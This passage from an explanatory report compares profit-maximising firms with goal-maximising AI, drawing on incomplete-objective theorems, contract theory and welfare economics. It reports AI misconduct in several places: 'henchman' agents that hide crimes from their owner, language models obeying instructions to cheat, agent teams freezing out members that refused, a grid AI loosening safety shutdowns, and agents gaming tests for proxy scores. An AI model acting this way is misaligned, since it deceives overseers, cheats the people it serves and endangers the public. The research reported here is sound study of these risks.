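- The harmless supernova fallacy covers reassurances that would make even an exploding star sound safe. One variety is "precedented therefore harmless", as when somebody claims that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations because people already live with corporations.
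- Derailing is saying that corporations are "the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligences are harmless or improbable. It changes the subject of a discussion about AI.

Stross is open to the second charge because he used companies as a template for how AI would behave, although he conceded one of the main differences by calling them "very slow". It is fairer to criticise Chiang for a weak argument than for derailing the discussion, because he did argue that nothing in the idea of superintelligence favours the ruthless version. A reader of Alexander's reply on Slate Star Codex defended Chiang on other grounds, writing that the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies that want money above nearly everything else, so making companies less amoral is part of making AI safe. If that is right, bringing up corporations doesn't derail the discussion.

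The differences between corporations and a maximising AI don't undermine every version of the comparison. O'Reilly's point about inherited objectives doesn't depend on the two being alike. Russell used the fossil fuel industry to illustrate how pursuing a fixed objective affects whatever it leaves out, so it doesn't matter that oil companies make decisions slowly and can't rewrite their own algorithms. But his example does require them to pursue their objective consistently. If oil executives were often lazy, frightened or public-spirited, the industry's record would be poor evidence about a machine that is none of these things.

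### What changes when AI does the work

Most of the restraints on companies come from people, and firms are starting to replace people with AI. On List's account of group agents, a company is made up of people, so it can't act unless some of them act. An AI system is usually only designed and started by people, and may then need little or no human input. A company that replaces its staff with AI becomes more like such a system. Researchers already have AI agents run simulated businesses, and some fear a gradual disempowerment in which institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.

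The fear of prison would weaken first. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, points out that the law restrains corporations by regulating the people through whom they act. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that serve their principal loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would leave the principal worse off. A henchman wouldn't be reckless, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But people obey the law partly out of respect for it, and henchmen have none. A prosecutor also couldn't offer a henchman a lighter sentence in return for evidence. If one ran the firm with the defective product, it would pursue the £8 million unless the law threatened its owner with something worse, and it might hide the crime from her so that she could truthfully deny knowing about it.

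Whether AI staff would refuse orders depends on how developers train them, and early results were poor. The psychologist Nils Köbis and colleagues had people and language models report die rolls on someone else's behalf, where higher numbers earned more money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42% of the people obeyed instructions to cheat outright, although obeying earned them a bonus, while GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Three other models behaved similarly, but all four date from 2024 or earlier. Explicitly banning cheating in the prompt also made them much less likely to obey instructions to cheat.

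Developers can try to build models that refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, points out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could make those others unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, as an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, observes that people normally reserve this kind of conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. In practice, refusal by AI may also be a weaker safeguard than refusal by employees, because copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. If the model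 misses a problem, all ten thousand copies may miss it, whereas one of ten thousand employees may call the regulator even when the rest stay silent.

To prevent harm, a refusal also has to stop the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were modelled on cases where American regulators had penalised a company, and in these the agents acted as consultants to a client that wanted more profit or lower costs. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher margins. The same aim had led the lender Countrywide into discriminatory lending, which it settled for more than $300 million.

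With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and wrote the proposal without them. But refusals accounted for only about 22% of the difference in the consulting tasks. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all, whereas a single agent worked on the whole problem. Human raters scored the proposals for ethics from 0 to 1, without knowing which came from teams and which from single agents. The teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

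The gap doesn't appear in every model or task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and a task about treating sepsis, but persisted in one about recommending news articles. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. One scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and another struggled to send emails in the right format.

The limits on speed and self-improvement would weaken too, since a firm could upgrade its whole workforce by switching to a newer model. Rivalry depends less on whether people or AI do the work. If competitors and regulators used equally good AI, the balance between them might survive, but a regulator that still worked at human speed would fall behind.

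### Language models are not plain maximisers

The AI side of the comparison also needs revising. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that the classic warnings treated an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for people. Language models learn by imitating human text, so their goals in conversation seem roughly human. Salib and Goldstein write that these models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind" and find it hard to imagine one consuming the world to keep counting its paperclips again and again.

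They also warned that this could change. Developers now give many language models a second phase of training, which rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. This phase resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found strange, and it could make models' goals less human-like.

A real firm and a real language model are therefore both some distance from being maximisers, the firm because of the people in it and the model because it learned from people's writing. If a firm replaced its staff with such models, its distance from being a maximiser would depend entirely on what their training had preserved from that writing. A computer can easily check profit, at least in a simulated business, so profit would be an obvious training target for a developer who wanted an AI to run a company.

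## Mathematical models of maximising an incomplete objective

Profit leaves out much of what people value, but pursuing it can do a lot of good. A bakery whose owner cares only about profit still feeds the village. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, sets out conditions under which pursuing an incomplete objective far enough is bound to make people worse off. They wrote about a human and a robot, but the proof would also apply to a firm that met the same assumptions.

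### The model and its theorem

The person in the model cares about L attributes of the world, such as output, clean water and leisure, and she always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

The human can't list all L attributes she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy that includes only J of them. This proxy is the robot's only connection to what she wants, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy's value is as high as resources allow.

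Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy omitted clean water and the river were still cleaner than its minimum. The robot could score higher by letting the river get dirtier and putting the freed resources into something the proxy mentions, so the state would not be final. This outcome need not be bad. If welfare were 2q + c, where q is output and c is the cleanliness of the river, a unit of effort would always do more good in output, and letting the river get as dirty as possible would be the right choice.

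Their main theorem needs two further conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every welfare level u, the set of possible states with welfare of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns are the usual reason this holds.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

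When both conditions hold, a robot pursuing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens regardless of which attributes she included or how the robot searches. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could fully optimise some incomplete proxies without ruining her.

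Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that ranks content. Welfare is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and optimises only the first two. The total can climb to 20, when every score is 5, but it ends at about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. They found that optimising any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss.

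### A firm beside a river

In a simpler example, a firm divides 100 units of effort between output q and a clean river c. The firm starts with 10 units in output and pursues output alone. The table gives welfare under two formulas, both with diminishing returns.

| Output q | River c | Welfare as √q + √c | Welfare as ln q + ln c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
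| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

Up to q = 50, more output makes people better off, and a manager could honestly report that the policy was working. Beyond that point, more output does harm. By q = 90 the whole gain is gone, and the last ten units do more harm than the first forty did good. Early gains from increasing a proxy are therefore poor evidence that increasing it further is safe. Someone who tracked welfare directly would see the gains shrink before they reversed, which would not be visible from output alone because it keeps rising.

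With square roots, a dead river leaves welfare at 10. This loss is bad but limited, so the theorem's most alarming conclusion doesn't apply. With logarithms, welfare has no lower limit, because it drops by about 2.3 each time the river gets ten times dirtier. Square roots might suit a river that people enjoy walking beside, and logarithms one that is their only source of drinking water.

The harm in this example comes from a shared budget, whereas in the harmful cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, it comes from extreme errors in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is merely useless, and strong when it is harmful. An investor who uses published accounts to pick the most profitable of ten thousand firms will do fairly well if the accounts contain only small mistakes,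 but if a few contain enormous frauds, she will probably pick a fraudulent one.

An objective can also fail to match what people want by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth a large reward M, but each visit is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy objective also gives a reward of M/20 for staying at an intermediate step, the agent maximises its average proxy reward by staying there forever. A firm that valued money slightly for its own sake could likewise hoard it and never spend it on its intended purpose. The result depends on the long wait between visits to the goal. If the agent could return quickly, a reward of M/20 would not be enough to make staying at the intermediate step the better option.

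### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first study a remedy that stops the robot from changing anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the river example this would achieve nothing, because all 100 units are in use and output can't grow unless the river gets dirtier. It would help a firm that had idle resources, or one that made two products and could shift effort between them. The harder problem is that somebody has to protect the many things the proxy omits without knowing what they are.

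The second remedy is to let the person update the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot is wasteful, because it could wreck the river for a tiny gain in output before she had time to react. In that case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore assumes that the robot never sacrifices an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. She can then name the attributes that currently matter most to her, let the robot improve those for a while, and choose again.

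At q = 10, an extra unit of effort adds three times as much welfare when spent on output as when spent on the river, so "raise output" is a good instruction. At q = 50 the two are equal, and the owner should stop raising output. An owner who checks after every ten units stops in time, but one who first checks after ninety finds the river dead. So the robot must change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and must not interfere with the owner's ability to change its instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the two remedies together can reach the best possible state, but only if the demanding assumptions of both hold.

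### Incentives and incomplete contracts

Economists had studied a similar problem in people thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over whether schools should pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

One of their formal examples is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, say eight hours a day, and doesn't mind how he divides it. For a fixed fee, he will split the eight hours as the homeowner asks. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, every hour spent on detail costs him money, so he spends no time on it. If a job done without care is worthless,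 the best contract has no bonus, even when she can measure speed perfectly.

The argument weakens when work on one task makes another easier. If practising arithmetic makes it easier to teach reasoning, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who can't measure the important work can use rules instead of rewards, forbidding whatever competes with that work.

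An experiment in Chinese factories gives the theory partial support. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) gave workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers gave up some quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Workers on piece rates had a reason to hurry even before the bonus.

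In most of this theory, the employer's profit is the real goal and the worker's measured output is the proxy. To treat profit as the proxy, we have to put society in the employer's place and the firm in the worker's. The advice would then be to weaken the firm's reward for profit or to restrict how the firm may earn it. But weaker rewards work on the builder because he will do some careful work for its own sake. A pure maximiser would not do that, so only the restrictions would help.

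The parties to a contract also rely on terms it doesn't state. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify every fact. The paper argues that AI objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons, so better engineering won't remove the problem.

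Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room and a vase is in its path, it will knock the vase over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase, because she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A rule against knocking over vases wouldn't solve the robot's problem, since nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict whether a community would condemn an action, and to count that against taking it.

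### How well the theorem fits firms

A firm works within law and custom, so its profit already reflects part of what a narrow description of its objective would omit. When Google's software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas, the company probably lost money by offending users, advertisers and employees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an algorithm for tagging photographs might do better if it were also rewarded for results that matter to the whole company, such as keeping staff and avoiding bad publicity. In that case, profit would be a better objective than a narrow measure of tagging performance. A tax on pollution similarly makes environmental damage reduce the firm's profit.

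The theorem assumes that the agent gives no weight to omitted goods. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents that give an omitted good a fraction, 1 − λ, of its true weight. It proves that such an agent puts too little effort into omitted goods, which is a much weaker result than unlimited loss.

If the firm gives the river half the weight that people do, it maximises √q + ½√c. It chooses q = 80 and c = 20, and welfare is 13.4, below the best possible 14.1 but above the initial 12.6. With a tenth of the proper weight, the firm leaves the river about one unit, and welfare falls to 10.9. Even when welfare is ln q + ln c, any weight above zero keeps the loss finite. Wang and Huang add that omitted goods are harmed less when work on the rewarded ones happens to help them, as when a factory saves fuel and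 so emits less smoke. For most firms, only this weaker version of the theory holds.

But the law can give an omitted good very little weight. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) studies the chemical company DuPont, which used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had entered the drinking water of nearby communities. They could have stopped using PFOA or paid a fairly small sum to reduce the pollution, but they did neither, and the company doubled production.

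Shapira and Zingales calculate that this could have been the profitable choice even if the executives had foreseen a billion-dollar penalty, as long as they put the chance of punishment below 19%. The penalties came 33 years later, and $1 billion in 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984, so at a 10% chance of punishment the expected cost was $10 million. Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, and a single case can't show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because it was a respected company that seemed unlikely to behave this way.

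Firms also break the assumption that the objective never changes. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) proposes letting shareholders vote on company policy, since many of them care about more than the share price. This would protect the river only if the shareholders care about it, because people downstream who own no shares have no vote. Lawmakers can also change a firm's incentives, but the firm can interfere with that, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy rules out. DuPont, for example, both hired former regulators and helped shape the 1976 American law on toxic substances, which exempted chemicals already in use, including PFOA.

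The theorem also assumes that the robot can always turn a loss in an omitted good into a gain in the proxy, but a firm often can't. Once nobody will buy more bread, a bakery gains nothing by polluting the river further, and damaging its neighbours' friendships wouldn't raise its profit at any point. The theorem therefore applies to goods that compete with profit for the same resources, such as clean water when dumping waste is cheaper than treating it.

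Finally, real firms stop well short of the maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind does worse than one acting at random, unless its designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what people want. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough, because it may be unattainable. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs a list of about a million. One example in the paper is an AI that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded partly for having few outages. It loosens the safety settings that trigger protective shutdowns, which cuts the number of outages but risks a catastrophic blackout.

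Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with very little information can do some good if its ability is limited enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Firms run by people may be in this position. But the basic version of their first theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas most business plans resemble something people have tried before. Goldilocks' Law also guarantees only that a safe level of ability exists for some objective, not that any actual firm is at that level. Suppose the firm by the river reaches only q = 60 because its managers are slow and its equipment is old. Welfare is then about 14.07, almost the best possible, and better managers and equipment would lower it.

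## Economic theory on when profit serves people and when it does not

The mathematics of incomplete objectives starts from what an objective omits. Economists have spent much longer on the opposite puzzle of how people who care only about profit can end up serving strangers. The usual answer is that they learn from prices what others want, as the story of the Soviet windscreen wipers illustrated.

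### Prices and the first welfare theorem

Prices also affect who gets a scarce good. Suppose a drought ruins part of the wheat harvest and the price of wheat flour rises. A bakery that seeks only profit switches some of its ovens from wheat bread to rye, while a bakery whose customers insist on wheat pays the higher price and keeps baking wheat bread. The scarce flour therefore goes to those who will pay most for it. Seeking profit is useful here because a baker who ignored the price would use flour that other people wanted more.

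The first welfare theorem makes this argument precise. Economists call an outcome efficient, or Pareto efficient, if no change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. Kenneth Arrow, who also proved the theorem about voting rules, and Gerard Debreu showed in the 1950s that markets reach an efficient outcome under these conditions:

- All buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none is big enough to change them.
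- They are rational and know what they are trading.
- Everything they care about has a market. This excludes externalities, and also public goods such as street lighting, which people enjoy whether or not they pay.

The proof depends on firms maximising profit. Suppose somebody proposes a rearrangement that makes Maria better off and nobody worse off. Maria's new basket of goods must cost more than she could afford at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, so the new baskets cost more in total. But people's total income is the value of the resources they own plus the firms' profits, and firms already maximise those profits at these prices. No feasible production plan is therefore worth enough to supply the new baskets, so the rearrangement is impossible.

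"Efficient" means less here than in ordinary speech. If one man owns all the food and his neighbours are starving, the outcome can be efficient, because feeding them would leave him with less. A second theorem partly addresses this problem. Under further conditions, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, if the government first redistributes wealth without affecting anyone's incentives, though real taxes do affect them.

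No real economy meets all the conditions of the first welfare theorem. Meeting them guarantees efficiency, but an economy that doesn't may still come close to it. *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects to the common misreading that markets can't be efficient if the conditions fail.

### An economy run entirely by machines

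McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies this kind of reasoning to an economy where humans take no part in production, even as managers. He suggests that people would "vote" on what the machines produce by buying what they want. An economy that responds to those purchases would be aligned with human values in one sense.

The objective he gives this economy is the sum of each good's market price times the quantity consumers buy. He then reviews a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Goods used up in production, such as the flour in a bread factory, have no consumer price, so the planner calculates a "shadow price" for them. Kantorovich showed that no small change to a production plan can raise the objective if, and only if, there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

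If a bakery process turns one sack of flour into 20 loaves that sell for £3 each, then, ignoring other costs, it breaks even when the shadow price of flour is £60 a sack. At that price, an idle process that gets only 15 loaves from a sack would lose £15, so it should stay idle. A new process that gets 25 loaves would make £15 a sack, and this profit means the plan can be improved. McAllester concludes that this kind of central optimisation is essentially equivalent to a free market in which separate agents pursue profit.

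He acknowledges several limits. Rich people have more votes than poor people, a problem he sets aside, though he thinks prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The model is static, and a plan can pass the test without being the best one available. Prices also change as output changes, so the machines would have to keep measuring them. He leaves open whether automated pursuit of the objective would have "alignment vulnerabilities".

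The objective can fail people in at least two ways. A clean river has no market price, so the objective gives it no value, which is the situation the incomplete-proxy theorem describes. The machines could also raise the objective by making people want things, for instance by selling products that are hard to give up. McAllester's argument is strongest for ordinary goods like bread, where buyers know what they are getting and the sale has little effect on anyone else.

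### Friedman's argument

The welfare theorem concerns whole markets, whereas Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) is about what an individual manager ought to do. Friedman argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is spending other people's money. Shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Friedman regards this as a tax imposed by someone voters did not elect.

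He also doubted that executives would spend the money well. Someone can know how to run a steel company without knowing whether holding down the price of steel will reduce inflation. He didn't object to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a good cause, since the money is hers.

Friedman's objection to the doctrine of social responsibility rested on his view of coercion. In an ideal market, he wrote, everyone who takes part in a trade agrees to it, whereas in politics the people who are outvoted have to comply. He accepted that politics was sometimes unavoidable, but he thought the doctrine would extend it to every human activity.

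Elrick and Thies complain that critics reduce Friedman to his headline, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. His full sentence adds that the business must stay "within the rules of the game" and compete openly, "without deception or fraud". The rest of the essay is consistent with this, because Friedman treated taxes and public spending as the proper work of government. He was defending profit as the right goal for a manager in a society where other institutions deal with the consequences.

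Friedman's own principle of unanimity is a problem for his argument when a factory pollutes, because the people downstream never agreed to the trade between the factory and its customers. His defence of the manager who maximises profit therefore depends on somebody else having made good rules. It is weaker when companies help to write those rules, as DuPont did with the law that exempted its own chemical.

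### Where profit and welfare separate

An externality violates one of the theorem's conditions, and market power violates another. A firm without competitors can raise its price above its costs. The price then no longer reflects what the good costs to make, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *Markets, Efficiency, and the Welfare Theorems* explains. Some people go without the good even though they would pay more than it costs to make.

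Sellers can also profit when buyers have poor information. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, gives the example of a seller who falsely labels apples as organic, so that buyers pay too much for them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to make this problem worse. AI agents can do more and more work cheaply, but checking it takes scarce human time. A firm may therefore profit from using unchecked work that scores well on its own measures but misses what people intended. The firm keeps the gains while others share the risk.

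Markets would still have a serious limitation even if every condition held, because demand depends on what people are willing and able to pay, not on how much they need something. Suppose a pharmacy has one tube of ointment. A rich man will pay £200 to clear up a mild rash, and a poor woman can raise only £20 to save her sight. The pharmacy makes more profit by selling to the rich man, and the result is efficient, since giving the tube to the woman would leave him worse off. No seller has lied, polluted or abused a monopoly. Better competition wouldn't change the outcome, so anyone who thinks it is wrong is rejecting profit as the objective, or the distribution of wealth behind the result.

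### A polluting industry under four sets of rules

The effects of two failures don't simply add up. Suppose an industry sells a product at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold. Each unit costs the firms £20 to make and does £30 of harm to people who live nearby.

Under competition, firms keep expanding until the price falls to their own cost of £20, so they make 80 units. The full cost of a unit is £50, so the best output is 50 units, where the last buyer values the product at £50. Each of the 30 units beyond that costs society more than it is worth. The gap rises steadily from zero on the 50th unit to £30 on the 80th, so the total loss is half of 30 × 30, or £450.

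A monopolist has to cut the price on all its units to sell one more. Its extra revenue from another unit is 100 − 2Q, which falls to the unit cost of £20 at 40 units, so it stops there. This is 10 units below the best output of 50, and the loss is only £50. A tax of £30 a unit brings the competitive industry to 50 units, because firms then behave as though they bore the harm themselves. The table shows who gains and who loses, in pounds.

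| | Output | Buyers' gain | Profit | Tax revenue | Outside harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Competition, £30 tax | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly, £30 tax | 25 | 312.5 | 625 | 750 | 750 | 937.5 |

Every firm in the table has the same motive, yet the loss compared with the best outcome ranges from nothing to £450. The competitive firms do the most harm and make no profit, so high profits are a poor guide to which industry is hurting people. The harm also depends on market structure and rules. Motive still matters, because if every firm counted the £30 as its own cost, the industry would stop at 50 units without a tax. But a single firm that did so would be undercut by the rest, like the owner who keeps her filter running on Alexander's lake.

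The monopoly does well here only because producing too little offsets the industry's excess pollution. If the harm were £10 a unit instead of £30, the best output would be 70 and the two losses would be reversed, with £50 under competition and £450 under monopoly. The right tax also depends on whether the market is competitive. The £30 tax corrects the competitive industry's output, but it raises the loss under monopoly from £50 to £312.50.

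The government also has to know how large the harm is. If it thinks the harm is £10 and sets the tax at £10, the competitive industry makes 70 units and the loss is still £200. The last column is also based on the assumption that a pound is equally important whoever gains or loses it, which the ointment example gives reason to doubt.

### What shareholders want besides money

Friedman told managers to follow the wishes of the owners and assumed that these were mostly financial. Hart and Zingales agree that managers should do this, but they reject his assumption. Many shareholders pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why a shareholder who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage wouldn't want her company to do the same. The share price doesn't show whether shareholders want this, because it reflects how much money investors expect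 from the company and not what they think of how the company earns it.

Friedman would reply that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good are separable, as with gifts to charity, but not when the harm is part of the business itself. In their example, Walmart may do more good by refusing to sell high-capacity ammunition magazines than by handing the profit to shareholders who then donate to gun-control groups. Shareholders also cannot use their dividends to reverse an oil spill.

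In their model, a company can earn $150 by a dirty method that does $60 of damage to outsiders, or $100 by a clean one. Society does better with the clean method, because the dirty one is worth only $90 after subtracting the damage. A shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she counts it in full), and she votes for the clean method if 100 exceeds 150 − 60λ. That requires λ to be above five-sixths, so a mildly conscientious shareholder would still vote for the dirty method.

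Even a company full of conscientious shareholders may not stay clean. Suppose the company is worth $100 if it uses a clean method and $150 if it uses a dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money offers $130 and announces that anyone who refuses will be bought out later at $120. A small shareholder reasons that her decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, she gets more by selling now, and if it fails, she can sell at $130 and buy back at $100. Everyone sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and gains $20. Nobody has a financial reason to do the reverse, since buying the dirty company for $150 and cleaning it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

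They add that American courts and takeover defences have made such bids much harder, which weakens this mechanism. They think some drift may continue because directors believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. The shareholder votes they propose would work differently from a takeover, because a shareholder who imagines casting the deciding vote has to take responsibility for the outcome.

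The model also complicates the claim that competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose the dirty method costs £20 a unit and the clean one £50. At a price of £70, choosing the clean method costs the owners £30 a unit in profit. If competition pushes the price down to £40, a clean company would have to close, but its owners would forgo only the £20 a unit they could have earned with the dirty method. Shareholders may therefore lose less money by refusing the dirty method when competition is stronger, although workers and managers who want the company to survive would not see closure as the smaller loss.

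Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* presents shareholder voting as having no downside, because shareholders who care only about profit can reject anything that reduces it. But Friedman had already objected in 1970 that shareholders who campaign for social causes are trying to make other shareholders contribute against their will. Voting doesn't remove that objection. If 55% vote for a cleaner but less profitable method, the 45% who depend on the dividends still contribute unwillingly. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' values differ enough, maximising market value might be the best available compromise. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, argues that their criterion explains why shareholders have begun pressing companies to take actions that may lower the share price.

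### Votes by pension savers

Whether investors would give up money for their values is partly an empirical question, and surveys are weak evidence because people can report good intentions without acting on them. In *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021) avoided this problem by persuading a Dutch pension fund for shop workers to let its members vote on whether it should put more pressure on companies that did badly on certain United Nations goals for sustainable development. The fund promised to follow the result.

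Of the 1,669 participants, 67.9% favoured the policy, 10.8% opposed it and the rest had no opinion. Among those who expected the policy to lower returns, 58% still supported it. The fund then raised the number of companies it was pressing from 394 to 568. In a second survey in 2020, after members had learned what the fund had done, 56.5% supported the extra pressure.

Only 6.7% of those invited to the first survey and 6.3% of those invited to the second responded, so respondents may care more about the subject than most members do. Their political preferences were close to the Dutch election results, which somewhat eases this concern.

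The same fund later held a vote on impact investing, which here meant lending to private firms for projects with a social or environmental purpose. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Investor Democracy*, stated the cost more explicitly this time, telling members that these investments could reduce their pensions. In total, 13,619 people took part. Among those who expressed an opinion, 47.9% wanted more impact investing and 15.6% wanted to stop it. The board agreed to raise the amount from €300 million to €1.2 billion. Before voting, some members learned that a panel of fellow members had recommended expansion, which raised support by about eight percentage points, so the overall result partly reflects that information.

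Both votes come from one fund in one country. *Are preferences for sustainable investments universal* (2022) found that social preferences were important in sustainable investing in all five countries it covered. Together, these results support the premise that many shareholders want more than money. They don't show that shareholders would pass the five-sixths test in Hart and Zingales's example, because members were not asked to give up a third of their returns in either vote.

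### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

In November 2026 Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asked whether market prices could also restrain AI agents that don't do what a firm's owners want. In his model, each firm gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent splits it between useful work and a task that earns a "proxy score", such as passing a software test without writing the software the firm needs. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and the score, and each extra unit of capacity it spends on the proxy task adds less to the score than the last.

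Suppose agents throughout the software industry start gaming their tests instead of doing useful work. Human engineers then have less AI work they can build on, so firms want fewer engineers at the old wage, and wages fall. Because useful AI work is now scarcer and the engineers it needs are cheaper, one more unit of it adds more to profit than before. An agent that cares somewhat about profit therefore has a reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline. It limits how much work agents divert, but output, wages and total profits are still lower than if they had diverted none.

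Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss, such as a failure that spreads between firms through shared systems. This loss would destroy part of everyone's income but leave the agents' scores untouched. As the loss becomes more likely, agents expect less from useful work relative to gaming the tests, so they divert more, which raises the risk further.

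The same economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. In one example, agents might divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. A third balance, at 35%, is unstable because small errors in expectations push the economy away from it. The example is extreme because the common loss destroys 99% of output. Under the model's formula, the chance of that loss is about 14% even in the better case and nearly 99% in the worse one.

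Owners who pursue profit don't account for their own effect on this risk. Pinter shows that, with a single industry and some diversion, firms install more AI capacity than is good for people unless the risk feedback is very strong. In a numerical example, they choose 1 unit when 0.86 would be best. With two industries, the result can reverse. If makers of electronic devices use more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity then raises welfare in one industry's case and lowers it in the other's, so the right charge depends on the market, as with the pollution tax.

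To gauge the likely size of these effects, Pinter asked four language models for plausible numbers, three times each. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss would be at most 1.3%, and that there would be no second, worse outcome. But the low diversion came largely from the models' own assumptions, and their numbers were guesses about a hypothetical set of firms. Two of their 36 more detailed scenarios implied chances of loss of about 68% and 83%.

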